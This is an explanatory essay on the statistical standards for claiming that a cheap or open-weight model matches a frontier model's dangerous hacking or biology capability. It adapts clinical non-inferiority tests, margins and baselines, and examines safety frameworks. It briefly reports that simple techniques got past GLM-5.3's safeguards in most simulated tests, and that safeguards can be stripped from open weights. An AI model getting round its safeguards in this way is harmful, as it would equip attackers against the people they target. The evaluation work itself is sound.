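# Statistical standards for claiming that a cheap model matches a frontier model's dangerous capability

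## What a claim of matching capability says

A parity claim is a statement that one AI model matches another at a given activity. When the activity is dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks or working with pathogens, the claim usually compares a small, cheap or freely downloadable model with one of the most capable models. In April 2026, Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported that small models had recovered much of the analysis behind the software flaws that Anthropic used to introduce Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from general release. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), made the broader claim that recent open-weight models perform similarly to frontier models released 4 to 7 months before them.

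Both claims assert that two models are alike. Showing this takes different evidence from showing that they differ, because almost any two models can look alike on a short or easy test. Medical statisticians have worked on the same problem for decades, and much of their work applies to AI models.

### Models, evaluations and scores

Frontier models are the most capable models at a given moment. Closed-weight models have always led on AISI's tests, which go back to 2023. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps its parameters (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) private, and users reach the model only through an interface the developer controls. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its users gain privacy and often pay less, but its developer can no longer monitor use, ban a customer or withdraw the model, and anyone who has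 the parameters can remove its safeguards. In a parity claim, the frontier model is the reference model, and the cheaper, smaller or open-weight model is the candidate model.

Carter Musheno, in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), calls a skill dangerous once it materially weakens some constraint on a credible route to harm. A model that explains uranium enrichment brings an ordinary person barely any closer to a weapon, because that person still has no centrifuges, but the same explanation might help a state with a nuclear programme more. A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or help somebody do, along a credible route to harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes tests ranging from automated question sets to trials in which novices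 attempt a simulated sequence of steps with and without a model's help.

Parity claims mostly rest on benchmarks, the automated end of that range. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so testers can give many models the same test. A model's success rate is the share of tasks it completes, or the share of its attempts that succeed. In AISI's comparison, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. The tasks ranged from 18 suited to a technically minded newcomer to 8 that call for ten or more years of experience.

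A success rate looks like a plain fact about a model, but it is an estimate. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 285 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) the score is 39.3%, with a standard error of 2.9 points. Nobody cares about those 285 challenges for their own sake. They stand in for a much larger stock of similar tasks, and a different 285 would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how different. For tasks that a model either solves or fails, it is

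√( p(1 − p) / n ),

where p is the success rate and n the number of tasks. With p = 0.393 and n = 285 this comes to 0.029, which is CAISI's figure. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score gives the 95% confidence interval, here roughly 34% to 45%. The "95%" describes the procedure. As Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, put it, if one repeated the experiment endlessly and calculated the interval each time, 95% of the intervals would cover the true value.

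Fewer tasks give a wider interval. At the same success rate, 41 tasks would leave about 15 percentage points of uncertainty on either side. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the overall score of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came from a single 41-task benchmark and had a wider interval than the other models' scores. The interval also covers only the chance variation from drawing one set of similar tasks rather than another, so it does not widen when a benchmark omits a whole part of the activity.

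### Four meanings of "matches"

People who say that two models match usually mean that their average scores are equal, so the claim depends heavily on which average they pick. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported its scores beside those of Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model at the time. On CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws and confirming that they are real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, the scores were 54.4% and 78.0%. In a separate six-hour test of attack development, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. The Axios headline *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) fits the CyberGym result well but the other two poorly.

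Two models with the same average score can also have different strengths. In Fort's summary table, GPT-OSS-120b and GPT-OSS-20b, two open-weight models from OpenAI, each passed two of three tests. Both spotted a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only the larger model worked out a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, and only the smaller model recognized that a suspicious-looking program was safe. Their discordance, the share of tasks that exactly one model solves, is two in three, even though their scores are identical. Three tests are far too few to measure anything, but such differences matter in practice. The smaller model cannot replace the larger one for someone who needs the OpenBSD kind of analysis, and someone with both models can pass all three tests. The Frontier Model Forum warns that evaluators who test models one at a time can miss the risk from people who combine them.

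When the concern is catastrophe, a model's average performance may matter less than the worst outcome it can produce. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over. On average it reached step 17, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and the strongest models did so in six or seven out of ten. If Kimi K3's true chance of success were one in ten and attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. That estimate is uncertain, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. It also may not apply to real attacks, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so failed attempts lacked the consequences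 they might have in reality.

In the same assessment, however, Kimi K3 fell short of the most capable models on ExploitBench. The most serious result on that benchmark is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on 20 on average. So Kimi K3 could reach the worst outcome when attacking a weakly defended network but did not reach it when developing exploits. Even so, a result of 0 in 41 is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 9%.

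Finally, two models may give a person the same amount of help. Evaluators call this help uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with a model than without it. Musheno cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. He also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect of AI on completing a multistage procedure. Help with a written plan is evidently a poor guide to help with laboratory work. Both studies compared people who had a model with people who had none. To show that a candidate model helps as much as a reference model, researchers would have to compare people using one with people using the other. Benchmark scores are at best indirect evidence of equal help, because benchmarks don't involve people using the models.

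### The clinical origin of "not much worse"

Researchers usually show that a drug works by comparing it with a placebo and finding a difference, but giving patients a placebo is sometimes unethical. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, gives the standard case, in which an available treatment already prevents death or irreversible injury and so cannot be withheld from trial patients. Researchers then compare the new drug with the proven one, which they call the active control.

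The new drug can be worth having even if it is no more effective than the active control. Schumi and Wittes mention fewer side effects and a simpler dosing schedule, and suggest that in preventing tuberculosis investigators might give up a little effectiveness for such advantages. The investigators need to show that the loss is small. Failing to detect a difference does not show this, since a small trial with a wide confidence interval can miss even a large one. A careless trial can also hide a difference, because if it mixes up who receives which drug, the two groups will have similar results however different the drugs are.

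The solution is to set a margin, M, in advance, which is the largest shortfall that still counts as a match. If C is the effect of the active control and T is the effect of the test drug, the test drug is non-inferior when the whole 95% confidence interval for C − T lies below M. Equivalence is stricter because the difference must also stay within the margin in the other direction. Investigators use it to show, for instance, that a generic drug behaves like the original. A test drug that turned out much better than the control would be non-inferior but not equivalent.

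In AI, the candidate model corresponds to the test drug, the reference model to the active control, and tasks to patients. The effect is a success rate or whatever else the claim is about. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) credited GLM-5.2 with matching the agentic capabilities (the ability to carry out long tasks with tools) of models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On CAISI's 285 hacking challenges, which test only part of that ability, Opus 4.8 scored 48.4% and GLM-5.2 scored 39.3%, a shortfall of 9.1 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the shortfall runs from about 1 point to about 17. The observed shortfall would fall within a hypothetical margin of 10 points set beforehand, but the interval extends well beyond it, so these results would neither establish a match nor rule one out. Comparing the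 models task by task would probably narrow the interval, since both faced the same challenges.

Public claims about AI models seldom include this calculation, because they don't state a margin. AISI did not say how far apart two models could be and still "perform similarly". A reader who would tolerate a gap of 3 points and one who would tolerate 15 can both accept the claim, but they will interpret it differently.

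The clinical approach is an imperfect fit for parity claims. Drug regulators mainly want to know whether a new drug works at all, and they use its closeness to a proven drug as evidence that it would have beaten a placebo. The FDA says a drug can pass this test without being "even nearly as effective" as its comparator. A parity claim is about the closeness itself, so a margin that would satisfy a drug regulator may be far too loose. US regulations have also stated since 1985 that two drugs may look similar because neither worked. Similarly, two models that both fail every task have matching scores, but this is not evidence that they are equally capable.

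### What people use these claims for

People cite parity in arguments about restricting models, releasing weights and how quickly defenders must prepare. Fort used his results to argue that the case for a restricted frontier model as the foundation of security work "looks overstated". Tom Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, went further, urging governments to spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing their systems. His evidence is mostly about ordinary hacking. He describes one unsophisticated attacker who used older closed models to break into at least 14 companies, and thinks an open model on the attacker's own computer would now do as well. Even if he is right, open models could still trail Mythos at the hardest work, which is where restricting Mythos would have its effect. AISI drew a more modest conclusion from its own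 comparison, treating the gap as time for defenders to prepare before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards.

Developers also justify releases by citing a model's similarity to existing ones. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained a version of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They concluded that it might add marginally to the biological capabilities of existing open models but did not substantially advance the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. The error to avoid here is the opposite of the one in a drug trial, because the new model might be unacceptably more capable than those already available.

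According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the EU's code of practice lets a developer avoid independent external evaluation by demonstrating that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Comparable benchmark performance is part of that demonstration, so a loose margin for what counts as comparable would exempt more models from external evaluation.

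The same parity claim can support opposite conclusions. In September 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) announced on Anthropic's behalf that models as capable as Mythos Preview, including GLM-5.3, had arrived. It warned that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had drawn a reassuring conclusion from the same premise. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, he saw little public evidence of harm and inferred that releasing Mythos openly in April would have been more or less fine. By the end of October, after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures, he largely stood by this but admitted to being nervous.

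Lambert's argument requires a closer match between GLM-5.3 and Mythos than Anthropic's warning does. If GLM-5.3 is much worse than Mythos at the work attackers care about, an uneventful month with GLM-5.3 available is weak evidence of what would have happened with Mythos. Anthropic's warning would still hold if GLM-5.3 were moderately less capable than Mythos, provided that GLM-5.3 is dangerous enough in its own right.

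## Choosing what the test must disprove

Lambert's argument and Anthropic's warning need different evidence, so a tester has to decide which claim to test before running anything. Every statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that stands until the results contradict it strongly enough. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to overturn the null hypothesis, so choosing it is partly a judgement about which mistake would do more harm.

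### Why "no significant difference" does not show a match

The usual null hypothesis is that the two models are equally capable. The tester calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the models were equal, and calls the difference statistically significant when that probability is below 5%. When it is higher, people often report that the models perform the same. In 1995 the statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland warned doctors against this inference in their note *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. A trial with no significant difference may have compared two equally good treatments, or it may have had too few patients to detect a difference.

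Suppose a reference model solves 12 of 20 tasks and a candidate solves 8. The p-value is about 0.2, so the difference is not significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from the candidate being about 10 percentage points better to about 50 points worse. If the true success rates were 60% and 40%, a 20-task test would miss the gap about three times in four, while a 400-task test would almost never miss it. Treating "no significant difference" as a match therefore lets anyone claim a match by running a small enough test.

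The same problem arises in computer science whenever researchers claim that a cheaper method performs as well as an expensive one. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, advises them to declare a margin before the experiment and test against that margin, because a test designed to reject equality cannot show that two methods are equal.

### The null hypotheses and the two one-sided tests

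Let d be the candidate's shortfall, meaning the reference model's true success rate minus the candidate's, and let M be the margin. A negative d means the candidate is better.

| Test | Null hypothesis | What rejecting it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | d = 0 | The models differ by some amount, possibly a trivial one |
| Non-inferiority | d ≥ M | The candidate is not worse by as much as M |
| Equivalence | d ≥ M or d ≤ −M | The models differ by less than M in either direction |

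The null hypothesis for equivalence has two halves, and the standard procedure tests each half separately, which is why statisticians call it two one-sided tests, or TOST. If d̂ is the observed shortfall and SE its standard error, the tester calculates

z₁ = (M − d̂) / SE and z₂ = (M + d̂) / SE.

A large z₁ is evidence that the candidate is not worse by M or more, and a large z₂ is evidence that it is not better by M or more. At the 5% level, the tester declares equivalence only if both exceed 1.645. Running two tests does not raise the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence above 5%, because both must succeed and the true shortfall cannot lie beyond both ends of the range at once.

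A confidence interval gives the same answer. The models count as equivalent if the whole 90% interval, d̂ ± 1.645 × SE, lies between −M and M. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side. Krishnamachari uses a 95% interval, which is somewhat stricter because it allows each test only a 2.5% error.

In CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.8, one half of the test passes and the other fails. GLM-5.2 scored 9.1 points lower. If we again treat the scores as independent and set the margin at 10 points, SE is about 4.1, z₂ is 4.6 and z₁ is only 0.2. GLM-5.2 is almost certainly not 10 points better than Opus 4.8, but it could easily be 10 points worse, so the comparison does not establish equivalence.

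Failing to show equivalence does not show a difference either. Two equally capable models compared on a test of that size would pass TOST with a 10-point margin only a little more than half the time.

### Reading the interval

The verdict depends on where the interval lies relative to zero and the two ends of the margin. The diagram shows seven invented 95% intervals for the candidate's shortfall, with a margin of 10 points. Further right means the candidate is worse.

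```
         -10   0   +10
A  [====] :    :    :         better by more than the margin
B     [======] :    :         detectably better, equivalence not shown
C         :  [===]  :         equivalent, no detectable difference
D         :    :[==]:         equivalent, detectably worse
E         :[==========]       no detectable difference, match not shown
F         :    : [=====]      detectably worse, match not shown
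G         :    :    : [====]  worse by more than the margin
```

The candidate is non-inferior in intervals A to D. E is the interval people most often mistake for a match, because it includes zero. GLM-5.2's result on CAISI's tasks looks like F.

Results like interval D occur in practice, though they sound contradictory. In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether the language of logic puzzles, English or Korean, affected language models' scores. They set a margin of 10 points in advance, the same tolerance they had used to calibrate the puzzles' difficulty. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, solved 49.5% of 2,400 English puzzles and 44.5% of 2,400 Korean ones. If the puzzles are independent, the 95% interval for that gap runs from about 2 to 8 points. The interval excludes zero, so the language almost certainly makes some difference, but it also fits inside the margin.

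All 12 models that scored above a minimum level passed TOST. For three types of puzzle, the same items appeared in both languages, so Choi and colleagues also ran McNemar's test, which uses only the items that a model solved in exactly one language. The test found significant differences for four models, with gaps of at most 4.8 points, which they describe as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". None of those four differences would remain significant after correcting for 12 tests, but DeepSeek's gap on the full set of puzzles would. The study compares each model with itself across languages, but the same reasoning applies to comparing two models. With a TOST margin of 5 points, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would not have passed.

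### What each decision requires

People draw at least four kinds of conclusion from comparing a cheap model with a frontier model, and each requires different evidence. For the claim about release in the table, the candidate is the model being considered for release, and the reference is the best model already available.

| Claim | Null hypothesis to reject | Intervals that support it |
|---|---|---|
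| "Restricting the frontier model is pointless" | The candidate is worse by M or more (d ≥ M) | A to D |
| "Releasing this model adds no risk" | The new model is better by M or more (d ≤ −M) | C to G |
| "The cheap model is safely behind" | The shortfall is no larger than M (d ≤ M) | G |
| "Defenders should prepare" | None, provided the results do not rule out a match | A to F |

Uren argues against guardrails and export bans on the grounds that restriction is pointless, and supporting that claim requires a test of non-inferiority. If testers wrongly report a match and a developer then lifts its restrictions, attackers gain an ability they did not have, and the people they attack are harmed. If testers miss a real match, the restrictions stay in place for no benefit and mostly hurt researchers and defenders who could have used the model. A developer can lift restrictions later but cannot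 undo an attack. This is a reason to keep the rate of false matches low, at most the 2.5% that a 95% interval allows, even if testers then miss some real matches.

To claim that a release adds no risk, a developer needs evidence that the new model is not better than existing ones by more than the margin. It doesn't matter if the new model is much worse, so a full equivalence test is stricter than necessary. Wrongly finding no added risk harms the public and may be irreversible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from Concordia AI and GLM's developer Z.ai, points out that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. The opposite mistake delays a useful release until somebody runs a better test. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) therefore puts the burden on the developer,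 who should publish weights only with credible evidence that the risks can be mitigated. If the danger is severe enough, a 1% rate of wrongly finding no added risk would be easier to defend than 5%.

To show that a cheap model is safely behind, testers have to show that the gap is larger than the margin, not just statistically significant. GLM-5.2 was significantly behind Opus 4.8 on CAISI's tasks, but the interval for the gap went as low as 1 point. Kimi K3's failure to achieve arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench is much stronger evidence, because its gap to the most capable models is above 20 points even at the end of each interval that favours Kimi K3. But Kimi K3 once took over a whole simulated network, so it was well behind at one kind of work but not safely behind in general.

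False reassurance harms people who put off repairs because of it, and anyone who depends on their systems. The rate of false reassurance should therefore be low, but capability tests support reassuring claims least well. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A success proves that a model can do a task, but after a failure, a more skilled user might still succeed with the same model.

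Defenders can reasonably prepare on much weaker evidence. After a false alarm, they have spent money and staff time on repairs that turn out to be less urgent, while a missed warning may do their customers far more harm. They should therefore worry mainly about ruling out a match too soon, and might require a 99% interval entirely beyond the margin before they stop preparing. But a failure to rule out a match may only reflect a poor test, since a three-task test rules out almost nothing. Large-scale preparation also needs some positive evidence that the candidate can do dangerous work, such as Kimi K3's one complete network takeover.

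### How safety frameworks compare models

Developers already use such comparisons to decide how much protection a model needs. They usually discuss them in terms of marginal risk, the increase in risk over some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a published safety framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, explicitly or implicitly took competitors' models into account.

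The wording of these provisions leaves the statistical claim unclear. Google DeepMind allowed for weaker security if a model's capabilities were not "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker security. Read literally, this is an equivalence claim with no margin, although the decision only requires that the model be no better. Williams and colleagues report that the marginal risk section of OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* let OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer's model reached the same "high" or "critical" category without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall risk of severe harm did not "meaningfully increase". This test is looser than non-inferiority because two models in the same category can differ widely in capability. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI (2026) still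 called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026.

A developer that overestimates a rival's model may lower its own safeguards without justification. Williams and colleagues consider this a real possibility, because published scores often come from tests that are not comparable and developers find even their own models hard to assess. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, it had not yet settled whether the model needed them. None of the frameworks explained how a developer would compare its model with a rival's or what rate of false matches it would accept.

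The choice of baseline can also change the answer. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), OpenAI's baseline for measuring help to novices with known biological or chemical threats was the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's was a world without generative AI. Meta instead asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A new open-weight model might add nothing to what last month's models offer but a great deal to what people had in 2021. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers did not consistently specify which kind of baseline they used.

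A baseline that moves with each release allows risk to build up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model counts as adding no risk if it beats the best available one by up to 5 points, and that each release then joins the baseline for the next. After six releases, the best model could be almost 30 points better than the original baseline, though every comparison was within the margin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a "boiling frog" dynamic, and Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. A fixed baseline would reveal the drift, but it wouldn't show whether withholding the latest model still prevents anything. Both comparisons are useful, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's new risk reports are to cover overall as well as marginal risk.

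Anthropic has moved towards judging risk across the industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company previously promised to keep its own models' absolute risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. The current version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for all developers, because society's risk depends on all of them. But it keeps a fixed point of comparison for one threshold, on novel chemical and biological weapons, and gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

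Tse and colleagues rely on comparison more directly. They consider the added risk of an open model minimal if it merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. They call for the most intensive testing of open models that exceed the closed frontier, standardised testing of those that match it and lighter measures for those well below it. They don't define margins for these tiers. Unless developers have to prove that a model is well below the frontier, they could place it in the lightest tier by testing it badly.

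Even a well-supported finding of equal capability doesn't establish that a release adds no risk. Williams and colleagues note that accidents, such as harmful health advice, tend to increase with the number of users. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also warns that if companies include the systems they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

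Some critics reject the whole approach. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* calls it an excuse to keep building dangerous systems, and compares AI developers to laboratories that each run a risk of starting a pandemic. Comparing capabilities cannot answer that objection, because it is about whether other people's recklessness excuses one's own. Practice in other industries gives the objection some support. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be globally at least as good as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

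### Where the clinical analogy fails

Two AI models can attempt exactly the same tasks, whereas most drug trials give each patient only one of the two treatments and rely on chance to make the two groups similar. Krishnamachari recommends a paired analysis when both models take the same tasks. The comparison then depends on the discordant tasks, which only one model solves. Repeating each task many times helps less than it seems to, because fifty attempts at each of ten tasks measure performance on those tasks well but still give a poor estimate for the wider activity.

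The default assumption in a non-inferiority trial is that the new drug is worse. That is cautious in medicine, because a mistaken approval would expose patients to an inferior treatment. For a dangerous capability, a match means that more people can do harm, so assuming that the candidate model is worse until somebody proves otherwise would leave defenders unprepared. A developer that hopes to publish a model's weights also has the opposite incentive to a drug company, because it benefits if its model does badly on dangerous tasks.

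Finally, unlike a drug, an open-weight model can change after it is tested, because anyone can train it further. A few weeks of training by someone else may make a model better than rivals it did not beat at release. Tse and colleagues therefore ask developers to assess both the version they plan to release and those that others could make from it, as OpenAI did when it trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible before releasing it.

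## Setting how much worse still counts as a match

GLM-5.2 failed to match Opus 4.8 at a margin of 10 points. At 20 points it would have passed as non-inferior, because the 95% interval for its shortfall ended at about 17. The scores give no reason to prefer either margin. Drug regulators expect companies to justify their choice of margin by first estimating the established drug's benefit, then judging how much of that benefit would be acceptable for patients to lose.

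### From an advantage to a margin

In its 2016 guidance, the FDA calls the established drug's entire advantage over a placebo M1. Investigators estimate M1 from earlier trials and usually take the cautious end of the 95% confidence interval because the estimate is uncertain. M2, the margin for the new trial, is the largest clinically acceptable loss of that advantage and can never exceed M1.

The guidance illustrates this with reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. In earlier trials, an older drug, streptokinase, had cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo. The lower end of the interval was 2.1 points, which became M1. A new drug had to keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. A trial comparing the two drugs ruled out an increase in the death rate that large, and the FDA approved reteplase.

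The same procedure works for AI models if a weak, freely available model takes the place of the placebo. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reference model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks and the weak model solves 20%. The reference's advantage is 40 points, with a 95% interval from 30 to 50, so M1 is 30 points. If q is the share of the advantage that a candidate must preserve, then

M2 = (1 − q) × M1.

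Preserving half gives a margin of 15 points, so the candidate's true success rate would have to be above 45%. Preserving 80% gives a margin of 6 points, and the rate would have to be above 54%.

M1 alone would be a poor margin for a parity claim. Given enough tasks, a candidate that solved 31% would pass, although this would show only that it beats the weak model. Using the cautious end of the interval also matters, because half of the observed 40 points would give a margin of 20, and if the reference's true advantage were only 30 points, a candidate could lose two-thirds of that advantage and still pass.

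The FDA describes preserving half of the established drug's effect as usual practice in trials of drugs that prevent deaths and heart attacks. It says this is partly because preserving more would often require impossibly large trials. Trials of antibiotics, which tend to have large effects, commonly use margins of 10 to 15 percentage points.

The European Medicines Agency has proposed a less accommodating approach. Its *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) tells companies not to pick an arbitrary margin just because they can achieve it. If a trial of feasible size cannot rule out an important loss, they should admit that they cannot meet the usual standard for showing non-inferiority. The public consultation has closed, but the agency still lists the guideline as a draft.

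AI testers can rarely argue as convincingly as drug companies that a smaller margin is impractical. Narrowing the margin from 15 points to 6 takes roughly six times as many tasks for the same chance of success. Good tasks are expensive to write, but testers don't have to recruit thousands of heart-attack patients, as some drug trials do.

The draft also says that preserving a fraction does not justify a margin by itself, because half of a very large benefit may be too much to lose. If a reference solved 90% of tasks and a weak model 10%, preserving half the difference would allow a margin of up to 40 points, and a candidate that solved just over 50% could "match" the reference. Whoever sets the margin still has to explain why losing the rest of the advantage doesn't matter.

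### When an old margin no longer fits

M1 usually comes from past trials, so investigators have to assume that the established drug would have the same advantage over a placebo in the new trial. Regulators call this the constancy assumption. The FDA gives the example of ACE inhibitors, a class of drugs for heart failure. They reduced deaths in trials whose patients also took diuretics and often digoxin, but patients now take other drugs as well, and nobody knows whether adding ACE inhibitors to those still provides the same benefit.

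An AI tester makes the same assumption when borrowing a margin from last year's benchmark results. Since then, developers may have improved the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, in ways that help the weak model more than the reference. Newer tasks may also be harder. Suppose the tester applies the invented 15-point margin to tasks where the reference solves 30% and the weak model solves 20%. The reference leads by only 10 points, so even the weak model would count as a match if the test had enough tasks.

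The FDA is especially wary of margins that rest on results from separate groups of patients. If historical recovery rates are 10–20% without treatment and 70–80% with it, the gap is large enough to support a margin. If the rates are 40% and 55%, the agency considers a 15-point margin unreasonable, because a different definition of the disease or better background care could easily explain the gap. The same caution applies to benchmark scores that two organisations obtained with different harnesses.

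Testers can avoid most of this by running the weak model alongside the other two. The equivalent in medicine is a three-arm trial, which compares a new drug, an established one and a placebo. The European Medicines Agency calls this the ideal design scientifically, although there is often an ethical objection to giving patients a placebo. That objection doesn't apply to running an old model on a benchmark.

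If the three models take the test together, the size of M1 emerges only with the results, but the tester can still fix q in advance. Let r, c and w be the success rates of the reference, the candidate and the weak model. The candidate preserves the required share of the advantage if

c − [ q × r + (1 − q) × w ] > 0,

and the tester checks that the whole 95% interval for the left-hand side lies above zero. This is a version of what regulators call the synthesis method. In the invented example, the candidate's true success rate would have to exceed 40% to preserve half of the advantage, or 52% to preserve 80%. These bars are lower than the 45% and 54% of the fixed margins, because the synthesis method does not start from the cautious end of the interval for the reference's advantage. The FDA generally wants the stricter method for showing that a drug works at all, but accepts synthesis for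 judging how much of the benefit it preserves. One drawback is that nobody can state in advance how many points of loss are acceptable.

### Which control to subtract

The reference's advantage depends on what the tester compares it with. The success rates in the table are invented, the reference's rate is always 60%, and the table does not account for sampling uncertainty.

| Control | Success rate | Margin that preserves half the advantage |
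|---|---|---|
| A person with no AI | 4% | 28 points |
| A person with a search engine | 10% | 25 points |
| An older open-weight model | 20% | 20 points |
| Last month's best open-weight model | 50% | 5 points |

A weaker control widens the margin and makes a match easier to claim. The tester should therefore choose a control that suits the decision, and do so before seeing any scores. For the claim that restricting a frontier model is pointless, the natural control is the strongest tool that attackers would have if neither the reference nor the candidate were available. Today that is usually an older open-weight model. Using no AI at all as the control would instead measure how much AI in general has added to the danger.

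A search engine is a sensible control when the concern is a novice asking a model for advice, as in much biology testing. But a search engine can't complete tasks by itself, so the tester has to recruit people to use it. Subtracting their success rate from the rate for a model working alone would mix the effect of the model with the difference between a person and a machine. The test therefore needs three groups of people, one with the cheap model, one with the frontier model, and one with only the search engine.

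A general impression of what people could do without the model is a risky baseline. ICH E10, a 2000 international guideline on control groups that the FDA adopted, calls comparisons based on such impressions "particularly treacherous" because the impressions are so often inaccurate. It also says that the margin cannot be larger than the smallest advantage the established drug would reliably have in the planned trial.

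This limit can leave no room for a margin. Suppose last month's open-weight model solved 50% of tasks and the 95% interval for the reference's advantage ran from −2 to 22 points. Because that interval includes zero, the test would not have reliably shown that the reference was better. The tester would need more tasks or harder ones. If those still showed no reliable advantage, the claim of a match would matter less, because the test would provide no evidence that restricting the reference denies attackers any useful capability.

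### Points, ratios and odds

A margin in percentage points is easy to understand but misleading when the reference model rarely succeeds. If the reference model solves 12% of tasks, a 10-point margin would let a model that solves barely more than 2% count as a match. The reference model would need about 8 attempts for each success, while the other model would need nearly 50.

A tester can instead set the margin as a ratio, such as requiring the candidate to succeed at least five-sixths as often as the reference. The tester can also use a ratio of odds, which are successes divided by failures. A model that solves 60% of tasks has odds of 1.5, and one that solves 50% has odds of 1, which is two-thirds as high. The table shows the success rate a candidate would have to exceed under three invented margins, which all give the same rate when the reference solves 60% of tasks.

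| Reference solves | 10 points lower | Five-sixths of the success rate | Two-thirds of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2% | 10% | 8% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 85% | 79% | 93% |

The FDA moved from points to ratios for clot-dissolving drugs because the death rate among patients on placebo had been falling. A drug that prevents a constant share of deaths saves fewer lives per hundred patients when fewer of them would have died without it, so a margin in points would have become too generous. A later drug of this kind, tenecteplase, was tested against alteplase. Earlier trials suggested that alteplase cut the risk of death by at least 22%. Tenecteplase had to preserve half of that, a cut of at least 11%, so the risk with tenecteplase could be at most 0.89 / 0.78, or 1.14, times the risk with alteplase. The upper confidence limit on this ratio in the trial was 1.104, and the FDA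 approved the drug.

For AI, the best scale depends on how success rates turn into harm. If an attacker tries once against each of many targets, a 10-point difference means ten more victims per hundred targets whatever the starting point, so it is reasonable to measure the difference in percentage points. If an attacker keeps trying until something works, the ratio of success rates matters more, because it determines how many more attempts the weaker model needs. But when success rates are high, the ratio understates the difference between models on attacks with many steps. Suppose an attack has 20 independent steps. A model that completes each step 95% of the time would finish the whole attack 36% of the time, while one that completes each step 85% of the time would finish it 4% of the time.

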